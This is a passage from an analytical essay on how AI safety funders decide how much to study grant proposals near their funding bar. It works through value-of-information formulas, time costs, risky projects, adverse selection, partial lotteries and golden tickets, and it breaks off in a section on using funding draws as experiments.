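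The sample can't be very small, though. With results for 20 projects and an observed correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.66. Narrowing that range to 0.2–0.4 would take about 320 projects. The Long-Term Future Fund received more than twice that many applications in its busy year to March 2023, so it could have had a rough answer by the time it closed.

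## When more evaluation of a proposal near the bar pays

A fund has to decide how long to study each application, but it can't measure how good its judgement is until years later. In 2022 Linch Zhang, then a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argued that junior grantmakers often spend too long on individual applications, including the ones they find hardest to decide.

### Two kinds of marginal proposal

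Clear cases need little study because the findings are unlikely to change the grantmaker's decision. Zhang divided marginal proposals into two kinds. Some could turn out to be either very valuable or very harmful. Others are worth about as much as the bar requires, and more study would only place them slightly above or below it, so a wrong decision about one of them loses almost no value. A long investigation is therefore worthwhile only when a proposal has a wide range of possible values and the investigation can narrow that range. Zhang thought few proposals met both conditions.

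Suppose a fund receives two applications for $50,000 each, both exactly at the bar. In one, a competent engineer wants to add features to a popular tool for testing AI models. The grantmaker already has a good idea of what this is worth, and a day of phone calls might move the estimate by 5%. In the other, an unknown researcher claims to have a new way of detecting deception in AI models. After a day with the right expert, the grantmaker might think the idea is worthless, or worth twice its cost. The fund should investigate the researcher's proposal, but it could decide on the engineer's at random.

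The argument also depends on what else grantmakers could do with the time. Zhang listed finding new applicants, advising the strongest grantees and designing new projects. Zhang thought these usually matter more than a better decision about a marginal grant, because the best grants do far more good than the marginal ones. Another grantmaker estimated that the top tenth of grants produce at least ten times as much value per dollar as the bottom tenth. These are impressions, and nobody seems to have counted how many marginal proposals are of each kind.

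### What an investigation is worth

It helps to measure value in dollars at the bar, where a project worth $60,000 does as much good as $60,000 spent on proposals exactly at the funding bar. If that project costs $50,000, its surplus is $10,000. A proposal at the bar has no surplus, so the fund loses nothing by rejecting it and spending the money elsewhere.

Without further study, the fund rejects a proposal whose estimated surplus is below zero, and gains nothing. An investigation would move the estimate, but nobody can know in advance which way, because a grantmaker who expected good news should already have raised the estimate. Assume that the possible movements follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s (unrelated to the s used earlier for heavy tails). Let d be the distance from the current estimate to the bar, divided by s.

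Raising the estimate by x standard deviations changes the decision only if x is greater than d. The fund then gains s × (x − d), the part of the rise above the bar, and otherwise it gains nothing.

To get the average gain, add up x − d over the part of the bell curve above d. The x terms add up to φ(d), the height of the curve at d. The d terms add up to d times the chance of landing in that part of the curve, which is Φ(−d). Therefore

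value of information = s × [φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)]

The result is the same for a proposal above the bar, where the fund gains by discovering that it should have said no.

| Distance from the bar (d) | Chance that the decision changes | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40s |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.20s |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08s |
| 2 | 2% | under 0.01s |

For the engineer's proposal, s is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, so investigating it is worth about $1,000. For the researcher's, s is about $50,000, so investigating it is worth about $20,000. If both proposals had been $10,000 below the bar, d would have been 4 for the engineer's, and investigating it would have been worth about two cents. For the researcher's, d would have been 0.2, and investigating it would still have been worth about $15,000.

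In *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) trace the integral behind this formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer, who worked on business decisions in the 1960s. Health economists use it to calculate what doctors and patients lose by not knowing which treatment is better. They often calculate the value of perfect information, which would remove all the uncertainty. No grant investigation does that, so s should include only the uncertainty that the investigation would remove. If a project's true value is uncertain by $50,000 and the findings would have a correlation of 0.3 with that value, s is only $15,000. A proposal's value can therefore be extremely uncertain and the proposal still not worth studying, because nothing the grantmaker could learn this month would reduce that uncertainty much. This is probably true of much speculative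 alignment research.

A short investigation can also look useless when a longer one would be worthwhile. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial by Reyes and Powell, applies the same formula to choosing experiments. It shows that when each experiment is very noisy, a series of them can be worth a lot even if the first alone is worth almost nothing.

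The same can happen with grants. Suppose a proposal is $25,000 below the bar, its value is uncertain by $50,000, and an hour of study estimates that value with an error of $200,000. One hour is worth about $90, because it almost never changes the decision. Eight hours are worth about $3,100, or nearly $390 each. Sixteen hours are worth about $5,000, so the return per hour is falling. Reyes and Powell recommend looking for the amount of study with the highest average value per hour. A grantmaker who always starts with a quick look, and continues only if it changes something, will give up on some proposals that deserved a full day.

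### Scoring carefully near the bar

The formula supports the Long-Term Future Fund's habit of scoring precisely only near its threshold, because the value of more study falls quickly with distance from that threshold. But the scores didn't show how much they might change with more study, so two applications that both scored 2.9 could differ in this respect as much as the engineer's and the researcher's.

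In 2023, Zhang described a typical applicant near the bar as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research and has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang would have rated the applicant higher after seeing signs of exceptional talent, and lower after learning of dishonesty or reckless behaviour. A twenty-minute call to a former supervisor could reveal any of these, so one well-chosen enquiry may be worth making even when an application looks ordinary.

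A fund could ask its managers to guess, along with each score, how much another day's work might change it. To check these guesses, the fund could record scores before and after a sample of investigations. The standard deviation of the changes would estimate s, and the fund could calculate it without waiting years for results. The estimate would be too high if managers overreacted to weak evidence, and it would go out of date if the fund changed how it investigates.

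Grantmakers can also choose what to investigate by considering what would change their decision. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, one grantmaker says he looks for whatever might make him say no fastest. That makes sense when a proposal looks good, but when it is just below the bar, he should look for whatever might make him say yes.

### What an hour costs

A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year, roughly what Muehlhauser told applicants at Coefficient Giving to expect, moves about $17,000 an hour over 1,760 working hours. An hour of the grantmaker's time is worth only the surplus it creates over spending that money at the bar, because the fund still has the $17,000 if the grantmaker works an hour less. Spending an hour on a question worth $1,000 can therefore be reasonable.

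The next table shows how long this grantmaker could reasonably spend on each of the two investigations, depending on how far the average grant exceeds the bar.

| Value of the average grant | Surplus per hour | Time worth spending to gain $1,000 | Time worth spending to gain $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times the bar | $850 | 70 minutes | 23 hours |
| 1.1 times | $1,700 | 35 minutes | 12 hours |
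| 1.5 times | $8,500 | 7 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 2 times | $17,000 | 4 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 10 times | $153,000 | under half a minute | 8 minutes |

If the bottom tenth of grants are at the bar and the top tenth are worth ten times as much, the average grant must be worth at least 1.9 times the bar. By that estimate, the engineer's proposal justifies four minutes of evaluation and the researcher's about an hour.

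That probably overestimates the value of an hour of a grantmaker's time. Estimates for the most promising grants tend to be too high, for the same reasons that funded projects tend to disappoint. And the strongest applicants would have been funded anyway, so an extra hour mostly adds grants that are closer to the bar than the average grant. If those grants are worth 1.1 times the bar, it's worth spending up to a day and a half evaluating the researcher's proposal.

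Most grantmakers also move less than $30 million a year, and a commenter on Hazell's essay put the average in AI safety at about $10 million. Someone at a small fund who moves $2 million a year, in grants worth 1.5 times the bar, creates a surplus of about $570 an hour. This person could justify spending nearly two hours on the engineer and more than four days on the researcher. Small funds should therefore study some proposals that a large funder should decide on quickly.

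The size of the grant matters just as much. If an investigation would shift the value of a $5 million grant by 5%, it is worth about $100,000 at the bar, which justifies 12 hours of the $30 million grantmaker's time at a surplus of $8,500 an hour. For a $5,000 grant, even an investigation that would shift the value by 100% is worth only $2,000, which justifies 14 minutes. Some funders already treat small grants differently. For example, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a $1 million round for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

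One study can also inform decisions on many proposals. If a fund has 40 applications for $50,000 at the bar, all based on the same method, and a study of the method would shift every estimate by 30%, that study is worth about $240,000, compared with $6,000 if it informed only one application. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, suggests in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that a funder with an uncertain $10 million decision next year might do well to spend $1 million now on reducing the uncertainty. For a grant at the bar, this pays whenever the research would shift the estimate by more than 25%.

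In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) proposes a similar way to reduce the work of evaluation. Funders would publish ready-made project plans and invite people to apply to run them. They would then judge each plan only once, and assess each applicant only on their ability to carry it out.

The grantmaker's time isn't the only cost. Kim reports that evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower. (Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

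Delay loses the most value when a proposal is strong. If a $50,000 project is worth twice the bar, a 5% chance that the applicant takes another job while waiting is an expected loss of $2,500. The fund loses nothing if a proposal at the bar falls through, unless it had a good chance of discovering that the proposal was much better than it looked. A fund that puts every application in the same queue makes its best applicants wait while it studies the doubtful ones.

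### Idle money and lighter investigations

In May 2026 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. Several readers wondered why Coefficient didn't investigate less.

The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could put an extra $10 million to good use. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who look into organisations for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to them. He couldn't see how that could work while Coefficient was urgently seeking staff and good organisations still lacked money.

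Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want other donors, or be able to use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might have funded it recently and be unable to check new claims every few months, or it might be waiting for someone at Coefficient to be free to investigate it. Lighter investigations would help only with the last two problems.

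Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 full-time grantmakers served them, which is 28 people, or roughly three average-sized organisations, per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio was not very informative because much of the job is creating organisations that don't exist yet. Some renewals already go through very quickly. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful but there is too little to spend it on, some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

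Another reader, Buhl, asked why Coefficient should hire more people instead of lowering its standard of rigour. Hazell answered in June that, in his subjective impression, AI safety grantmakers were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year before.

Whether Coefficient's staff should spend time creating projects depends on how good those projects are. Muehlhauser says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. If a grantmaker can approve $17,000 of applications an hour at 1.1 times the bar, the surplus over the bar is $1,700 an hour. A grantmaker who moves a fifth as much money an hour by creating projects needs them to be worth 1.5 times the bar to produce the same surplus.

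Stein-Perlman thinks they can be worth much more than that. Finding a $1 million project at ten times the bar creates a surplus of $9 million. Funding a $1 million project worth 1.5 times the bar, or stopping one worth half the bar, gains only $500,000, an eighteenth as much. The expected gain from evaluation is smaller still, because a fund doesn't know beforehand which of its decisions are wrong. If a proposal at the bar is equally likely to be worth 1.5 times or 0.5 times the bar, finding out is worth $250,000 on average.

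But the comparison leaves out how long a search takes and how often it fails. If a tenfold project takes three months to find, the search yields about $20,000 an hour, and a fund would do just as well by settling one of these $1 million cases in 12 hours. If half of such searches fail, the fund could spend 24 hours on the case and still do as well. Stein-Perlman warns that many of the post's claims come from reasoning, not experience, and no funder has published how often its searches succeed.

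A fund with idle money and no time to study an application should decide on the information it has, and approve the application if its expected value is above the bar. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject plausible proposals, or leave them waiting, for lack of staff. If a $50,000 proposal seems on a first reading to be worth 1.2 times the bar, approving it at once gains $10,000 on average compared with rejecting it. But a proposal that is plausibly above the bar can still have an expected value below it. If a proposal has a 40% chance of being worth 1.5 times the bar and a 60% chance of being worth half the bar, its expected value is 0.9 times the bar, and a fund that can't investigate should turn it down.

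Lighter checks may also attract worse applications. A funder known to approve applications after a quick look gives applicants a reason to exaggerate, and Stein-Perlman advises giving up a little value to be harder to exploit. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each application separately.

### Projects that might do harm

A fund can lose no more than the grant on a harmless project. If a project could do damage, the loss can be many times the size of the grant, which makes further evaluation much more valuable.

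A $50,000 project might have a 95% chance of being worth $130,000 and a 5% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected surplus is $73,500, so the fund would approve it unchecked, and a check that spotted every failure would save only 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. If the project instead did $1 million of harm in those 5% of cases, perhaps by making a dangerous capability easier to build, its expected surplus would still be positive, at $23,500, and a fund that didn't look further would still approve it. But the same check would then be worth $52,500, more than the grant itself. If the check also wrongly blocked one good project in ten, that would cost $7,600, leaving the check worth $44,900.

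The bell-curve formula would put the value of this check at $87,000, because it treats a very large gain as being as likely as a very large loss. Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead when values don't follow a bell curve. When a project has one rare and terrible outcome, listing the possible outcomes and their chances, as here, is safer.

Stein-Perlman makes the same distinction for small grants. In the comments on *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, he suggests funding every small project that seems great, provided it is hard to imagine regretting the grant much more than simply wasting the money. He adds that a larger share of small projects in his own area fail this test.

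People disagree about how much screening the whole field needs. In a discussion of rejected grants, a commenter from Manifund compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding everything yields 600 units of net good. Screening out the four harmful projects would raise this to 1,000, but a screen with more than a 40% chance of also rejecting the good project would be worse than no screen. In the second set, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm, so careful screening is essential. The commenter believed the real world is closer to the first set, partly because the best projects often look unpromising at the start. Others pointed out that a startup investor can lose only the investment, while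 a careless alignment project can damage the field.

### Proposals that other funders have turned down

An application may look better than it is because the people who know its faults have already turned it down, which is a form of *adverse selection*. A fund that sees only the application cannot tell whether other funders rejected the project or never saw it.

Suppose half of all applicants have good projects, each costing $50,000. A good project is worth $125,000 and a bad one nothing. Half the applicants have already applied to a larger fund, which accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Among applicants who still need money, 41% have good projects, just enough to justify a grant. But the share is 50% among those who never applied to the larger fund and only 22% among those it rejected. Sending one email to ask which group an applicant belongs to is worth about $6,900.

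Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023) describes problems that a second funder might miss, with details changed to protect the applicants. An academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another application came with endorsements, but the Long-Term Future Fund's managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. In a third case, a different funder warned of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Some donors had also backed projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would fund them, when it had already rejected them.

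A past rejection is often weaker evidence than these cases suggest, because Zhang chose them partly for their risks. The fund mostly rejected projects because it thought the expected results didn't justify the cost, and another funder might reasonably disagree. Funders also reject some proposals for bad reasons, or because they don't fund that kind of work.

Checking with other funders adds delay, and some information is too private for them to share. A fund that works in rounds can send out a single list of 40 names and ask for warnings, but one that accepts applications all year has to make its enquiries one at a time. The commenter from Manifund said that Manifund had consulted other funders about 2 of its roughly 20 grants, and thought the effort was worthwhile mainly for grants above about $50,000.

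Funders who consult each other also risk copying each other's mistakes. If one fund rejects a project because its adviser disliked the idea, and three others follow, all four rejections rest on one review. Another commenter therefore wanted each funder to make its own scientific judgements. A second funder can still learn a lot by asking the first for facts, such as whether the applicant finished their last project, and asking its own expert about the idea.

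A well-founded worry about an applicant can turn out to be wrong. Zhang once noticed some minor warning signs in an applicant's history and began to investigate, then learned that another funder had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

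## Partial lotteries and what they can test

When further study of proposals near the funding bar wouldn't be worthwhile, a fund can choose among them by their existing scores or by drawing lots. A *partial lottery* combines the two. The fund accepts the proposals that reviewers rate highest, rejects the ones they rate lowest, and draws lots among the rest until the money runs out.

Suppose a fund has 100 proposals that all cost the same, and money for 30. It accepts the top 20 by score, rejects the bottom 60, and randomly draws 10 winners from the 20 in between, so each of those 20 has a 50% chance of being funded.

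A draw this narrow loses very little value. If scores follow a bell curve, the proposals ranked 21st to 30th average 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, and those ranked 21st to 40th average 0.53 above it. By the selection formula, each grant awarded by lot is worth about 0.15 × r × σ less than one awarded by score, or 0.04σ when r is 0.3. Over all 30 grants, the fund keeps 96% of the value its reviewers add compared with choosing at random. If value has a heavy tail instead (with s = 2 and r = 0.3), the 30 grants lose about 2% of their total value.

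A wide draw loses far more value. If the fund drew all 30 winners from its top 60 proposals, it would keep only 56% of the value its reviewers add. With the heavy tail, its grants would lose 24% of their value.

### The case for drawing lots

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) use peer review to identify applications worth funding and then choose among them by lottery. They had worked on the reanalysis in which review scores explained less than 1% of the variance in citations among the NIH's best-scoring grants. They concluded that reviewers can't rank good applications, so asking them to wastes time and lets bias in.

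Low success rates make the problem worse. When the NIH designed its review system, it funded more than half of applications, but by 2016 some of its institutes funded only about 10%. At that rate one harsh reviewer can get an application rejected, so each reviewer's tastes and prejudices matter more. The system is also expensive, as the NIH's review office cost $110 million a year and relied on more than 24,000 scientists to review about 75,000 applications.

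Fang and Casadevall also compared grants to shares. Few professional investors beat the market for long, and in one simulation a random strategy did about as well as four conventional ones, with less risk. This comparison is weak. A random share is a reasonable purchase because its price already reflects much of what other investors know. Grant proposals have no market price, so a bad one can cost as much to fund as a good one.

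Their main argument is better, but it proves less than they wanted. Choosing the better-scoring half of the same NIH grants would have gained about 16% more citations than choosing at random, and the projects below its cutoff that the NIH funded in 2009 earned somewhat fewer citations per dollar than regular ones. A lottery ignores this information, so a fund that uses one should get something in return, such as less work, less bias or a way to test its own decisions.

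### Who goes into the draw

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the uncertainty in its scores to decide which proposals enter the draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) describe the method, which several of them developed while working there, in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the proposal's true quality, the reviewer's usual severity and random error. It uses the scores to calculate how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others.

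These probabilities give every proposal an *expected rank*, which is 1 plus the sum of each rival's chance of being better. If a proposal has three rivals with 90%, 50% and 20% chances of being better, its expected rank is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.6.

The foundation then sorts proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional line at the last one it can afford. Each proposal has a range that contains its true rank with 50% probability. The foundation accepts proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and holds a lottery among those whose ranges cross it.

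Heyard and colleagues tried this on 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in February 2020. Three panels would have needed no draw. The other two would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided only 4 of the 32 fellowships. The draws were small partly because the foundation chose a 50% range, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice. A 95% range would have sent more proposals into the draw.

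The ranking method seems useful even without a lottery. In 500 simulated panels, the mean squared error in the proposals' ranks was 3.7 with this method, compared with 4.3 when ranking by average score. A fund could rank proposals this way and accept them from the top down.

A fund that trusts its model should choose the set of proposals with the highest expected value rather than hold a lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, proved that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviewers never gains expected value by randomising. A lottery's expected value is an average over the sets of proposals it might select, so it can't be higher than the expected value of the best set.

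Goldberg and colleagues think a lottery makes sense when a fund doesn't trust any such probabilities and has only a range of plausible quality for each proposal. Suppose the fund can afford one of two proposals, and their ranges are 4 to 6 and 3 to 5. The ranges overlap, so either could be better. If the fund simply picks the first, it will miss the better proposal if that is the second. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever that is. Their algorithm, MERIT, extends this to thousands of proposals. It looks for the lottery that would pick the most top proposals on average under the least favourable true ranking the ranges allow.

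Few philanthropists need protection against the least favourable ranking, though. A range of 4 to 6 is still some evidence that a proposal is better than one with a range of 3 to 5, and a fund that aims to do the most good on average should use that evidence. In simulations with a standard model of reviewer error, MERIT did about as well on average as existing methods and better only in the worst case.

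In most lotteries in use, a tiny change in one score can also move a proposal from certain rejection into the draw, a flaw that applicants are likely to notice. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, and found that changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. They suggest letting the chance rise steadily with the score. In one of their examples, a fund has two grants for four proposals, scored from 0 to 1. Each proposal's chance is twice its score, minus 0.6, so a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and 0.7 gives 80%. Proposals at 0.3 or below have no chance, and those at 0.8 or above are sure to win. The fund chooses the 0.6 so that the four chances add up to two, the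 number of grants.

This design gives up less quality than an equal draw over the same proposals, because better scores still help.

### Six schemes

New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major government funder to use a lottery in 2013. Its Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 for health research that could overturn existing ideas (Liu, Choy and colleagues, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 2020). In 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a draw to "Experiment!", its programme for risky projects (Knoke, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation). The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, and reports the results up to 2025 in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

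Two more schemes fund work other than research. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a lottery at the University of Leeds for projects to improve research culture. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied Freiraum, a German programme for new ideas in higher education. Freiraum holds its draw before anyone writes a full proposal.

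| Scheme | What goes into the draw | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–19 | Applications that at least two of three panel members approve | 394 applications, 86 approved, 56 funded |
| Volkswagen Foundation, from 2017 | All eligible proposals on a shortlist | 80–120 shortlisted per round; the jury chose 15–20, and the foundation drew as many again |
| British Academy, 2025 round | Applications above a quality threshold | 1,200 applications, about 60% usually pass, 212 funded |
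| Swiss foundation, February 2020 (simulated) | Proposals whose range crosses the funding line | 79 proposals discussed, 8 in draws, 4 funded by lot |
| University of Leeds, 2023 | Applications that meet five of six criteria | 26 applications, 6 in the draw, 1 funded by lot |
| Freiraum, 2024 | All eligible short statements | 5,792 statements, 500 drawn, 152 funded after review |

The role of chance varies widely between partial lotteries. In New Zealand, the panels rejected 78% of applications, and in 2016 and 2018 the council could afford to fund everything they approved. Over seven years, only 30 applications lost because of the draw. At the British Academy, an application that passed the threshold in 2025 had roughly a 30% chance of being funded (British Academy, 2025). If the assessors could have ranked all the applications as well as they sorted them, this partial lottery achieved about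 44% of the gain a full ranking would have produced.

### Attitudes and diversity

Liu and colleagues surveyed New Zealand applicants and found that 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, while 25% did not. Only 40% would accept one for other kinds of grant. Winners were more favourable (78%) than applicants the panel had declined (44%), and were also far more likely to answer the survey. But 74% of the 50 who replied before knowing their result accepted the lottery, so support doesn't come only from winners.

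Opinion elsewhere is more divided. Freiraum applicants split almost evenly between a lottery followed by review and ordinary review. In the small Leeds scheme, 3 of the 12 applicants who answered said the lottery had put them off, and none said it had attracted them. The head of the British Academy has said that rejected applicants accept a lottery's outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

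Several schemes report more diverse winners. At the British Academy, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 11% to 17% of awards after it introduced a lottery. But they also went from 13% to 19% of applications, so their share of awards stayed two percentage points below their share of applications, and the main change was in who applied. That may well be a benefit of the lottery, if people had stayed away because they expected bias, but it doesn't show that the draw removed bias from the academy's decisions.

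At the Volkswagen Foundation, women led one in six funded projects before the draw and one in four after it. Knoke attributes the increase to the draw helping junior researchers, who are more often women. Among Freiraum's winners, the share of women rose from 38% to about 47%. However, the lottery there replaced a first-come, first-served procedure, which could easily have favoured people with more free time, so the change is weak evidence about ordinary peer review.

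The comparable worry for an alignment funder is a shortage of unusual ideas or of applicants from outside a small community. A lottery could help with either only if those applicants get into the draw, and in most of these schemes reviewers with the usual tastes still decide who gets in.

### Do lotteries save time?

Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the cost of choosing grants, while reviewing accounts for 10% and administration for 5%. Studies in several fields found that a proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. At success rates of 10% to 25%, applicants together spend 100 to 500 days writing proposals for every project funded.

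In the New Zealand survey, three quarters of applicants said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their proposal, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said more. This doesn't support the argument, often made by supporters of lotteries, that applicants will spend less time on a proposal when luck partly decides the outcome. Applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. The median application took 10 days, which is short by the standards of science funding, but the form was only six pages.

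A lottery can even increase total work by attracting more applicants. The British Academy used to get about 600 applications a round and now gets 1,100 or more. Applicants as a group are spending more time than before unless the time spent on each application has fallen by nearly half.

Reviewers may save more time. At Leeds, the number of reviewers fell from 20 to 14, and they finished every review, whereas 15 reviews were left unfinished the year before. But the university had also replaced ten scored criteria with six yes-or-no questions and cut the number of reviewers per application from three to two, neither of which requires a lottery.

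Freiraum saves a lot of time because most applicants never write a full proposal. In 2024, they first sent a statement of up to 1,500 characters. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in staff and applicants' time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The difference is 18% of Freiraum's €50 million grant budget.

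Drawing first also leaves reviewers fewer proposals to choose from. They picked 152 of 461, or one in three. The estimates imply that they would have picked about one in 28 under ordinary review. By the selection formula, Freiraum's reviewers therefore added only half the value they could have. If r is 0.3 and the average proposal is worth 1σ, the grants were worth 20% less, a loss of about €10 million, slightly more than the €8.9 million saved. If r is 0.1, the loss is about €4.5 million and drawing first is the better choice. It might also be better for an alignment fund with weak reviewers and many applicants, especially since the time applicants spend on proposals would otherwise go to alignment research.

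### Results on research quality

There is very little evidence on how research funded by lottery compares with research chosen by panels. The most direct comparison is from the Volkswagen Foundation, where 60% of the projects selected by the jury and 60% of those selected by lottery led to publications. The foundation concluded that the lottery hadn't reduced quality.

This is reassuring, but the test was weak. The whole programme funded only 183 projects, some before the draw existed. Even with 80 projects in each group, the true publication rates could differ by 15 percentage points. If the jury's judgement had a correlation of 0.15 with success among shortlisted proposals, we would expect about 68% of its projects to produce publications, which is too close to the rate for drawn projects for the comparison to detect the difference reliably. The draw also included the jury's own choices,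 which makes the two groups more alike. Counting projects with publications also gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

New Zealand's lottery produced a randomised trial of a different question, whether winning funding makes researchers more productive. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared applicants who won the draw with applicants who lost it, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

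The interval includes a 39% increase in papers, so this result doesn't show that the grants were useless. In a statement from Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, Philip Clarke, who worked on the trial, called the results inconclusive but an important proof of concept. The trial also doesn't compare the draw with a panel, because the council chose all the winners and losers in the same way.

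The British Academy doesn't have research results from its trial yet. Its grants last up to two years, and it has extended the trial to 2028 partly to have time to measure those results.

### Golden tickets

A draw treats every proposal in it alike, but some funders want to back the ones that a single reviewer loved. Under a *golden ticket*, one reviewer can fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang reports that the Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer one such vote per round since 2017, and that the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget. Candidates for a golden ticket are common. In one set of 239 unfunded Swiss proposals, 22% had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

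Wang tested the idea on papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and, under each rule, picked enough of the top papers that accepting them would have increased that year's acceptances by 10%. Wang then looked up their citations two years later. The table compares each rule with a lottery over all the rejected papers, in percentiles of that year's citations.

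| Rule | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement, in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer much keener than the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the best average scores beat papers with one strong supporter by 7.75 percentiles. Wang had decided to treat two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than 5 percentiles, and by that standard one reviewer's strong support was no better than a lottery. With half as many extra places, the data were too noisy to support that conclusion. A matched comparison of 698 pairs of papers with the same average score also found little benefit from one reviewer's support. Papers that at least one reviewer had scored above the estimated acceptance line did only 0.2 percentiles better.

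The first row also shows that a conference that chose its extra papers by lot, in a very wide draw, would lose 6.6 percentiles, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.13 between average scores and citations among rejected papers, which is low but clearly useful.

Grants might not give the same result. ICLR is close to alignment in subject, and many alignment researchers submit papers there, but its reviewers read finished papers, whereas grant reviewers judge plans. A grant reviewer who is keen on an unfinished idea might know something the others don't, such as an unpublished result or how able the applicant is. But a plan also leaves more room for wishful thinking than a finished paper does.

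The test also used high scores in place of real golden tickets, and reviewers can give high scores freely. At ICLR, 62% of rejected papers had at least one score above the acceptance line. Someone with only one ticket per round would use it more carefully. Citation percentiles also understate exceptional successes, because a paper with 10,000 citations ranks barely above one with 1,000. If golden tickets work by finding a rare breakthrough, this test would probably miss their benefit.

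An earlier study, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, used grants but had a worse sample. It analyzed the 227 biomedical grants for which Gallo and colleagues had linked better scores to more citations, and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. But in nearly all the disagreements, one reviewer disliked a project that the others supported. Proposals with a single supporter had poor average scores and so were almost never funded, so the study included hardly any of the cases that a golden ticket is meant for.

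Alignment funders face such cases regularly. A common one near the Long-Term Future Fund's funding bar was a student project that a prominent researcher admired and the fund's managers didn't. The S-Process already allows something like a golden ticket, because a single funder can pay for a project alone. On present evidence, a fund that relies on averages shouldn't expect to gain by adding golden tickets, but Wang's results don't rule out a gain from rare, carefully chosen ones.

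### A draw as an experiment

The best reason for a small alignment fund to hold a draw may be to learn what its marginal grants achieve. Chance alone decides which proposals in the draw are funded, so if the winners later do better than the losers, the funding caused the difference. The size of that difference shows how much the marginal grants achieve.

Suppose a fund has 80 proposals near its bar, each for $50,000, and picks 40 by lottery. Two years later, 30 of the winners have done their projects, but so have 24 of the losers, using savings or someone else's money. The $2 million therefore produced only about 6 extra projects, at about $333,000 each, though a fund that tracked only its own grants would have counted 30 successes. With this result, the fund should look for applicants with fewer alternatives. If only 4 of the losers had done their projects, the same money would have produced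 26 extra projects, at about $77,000 each, and the fund should consider lowering its bar.

The number of proposals such a test requires depends on the size of the difference. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations,

proposals per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| What the fund wants to detect | d | Proposals per group |
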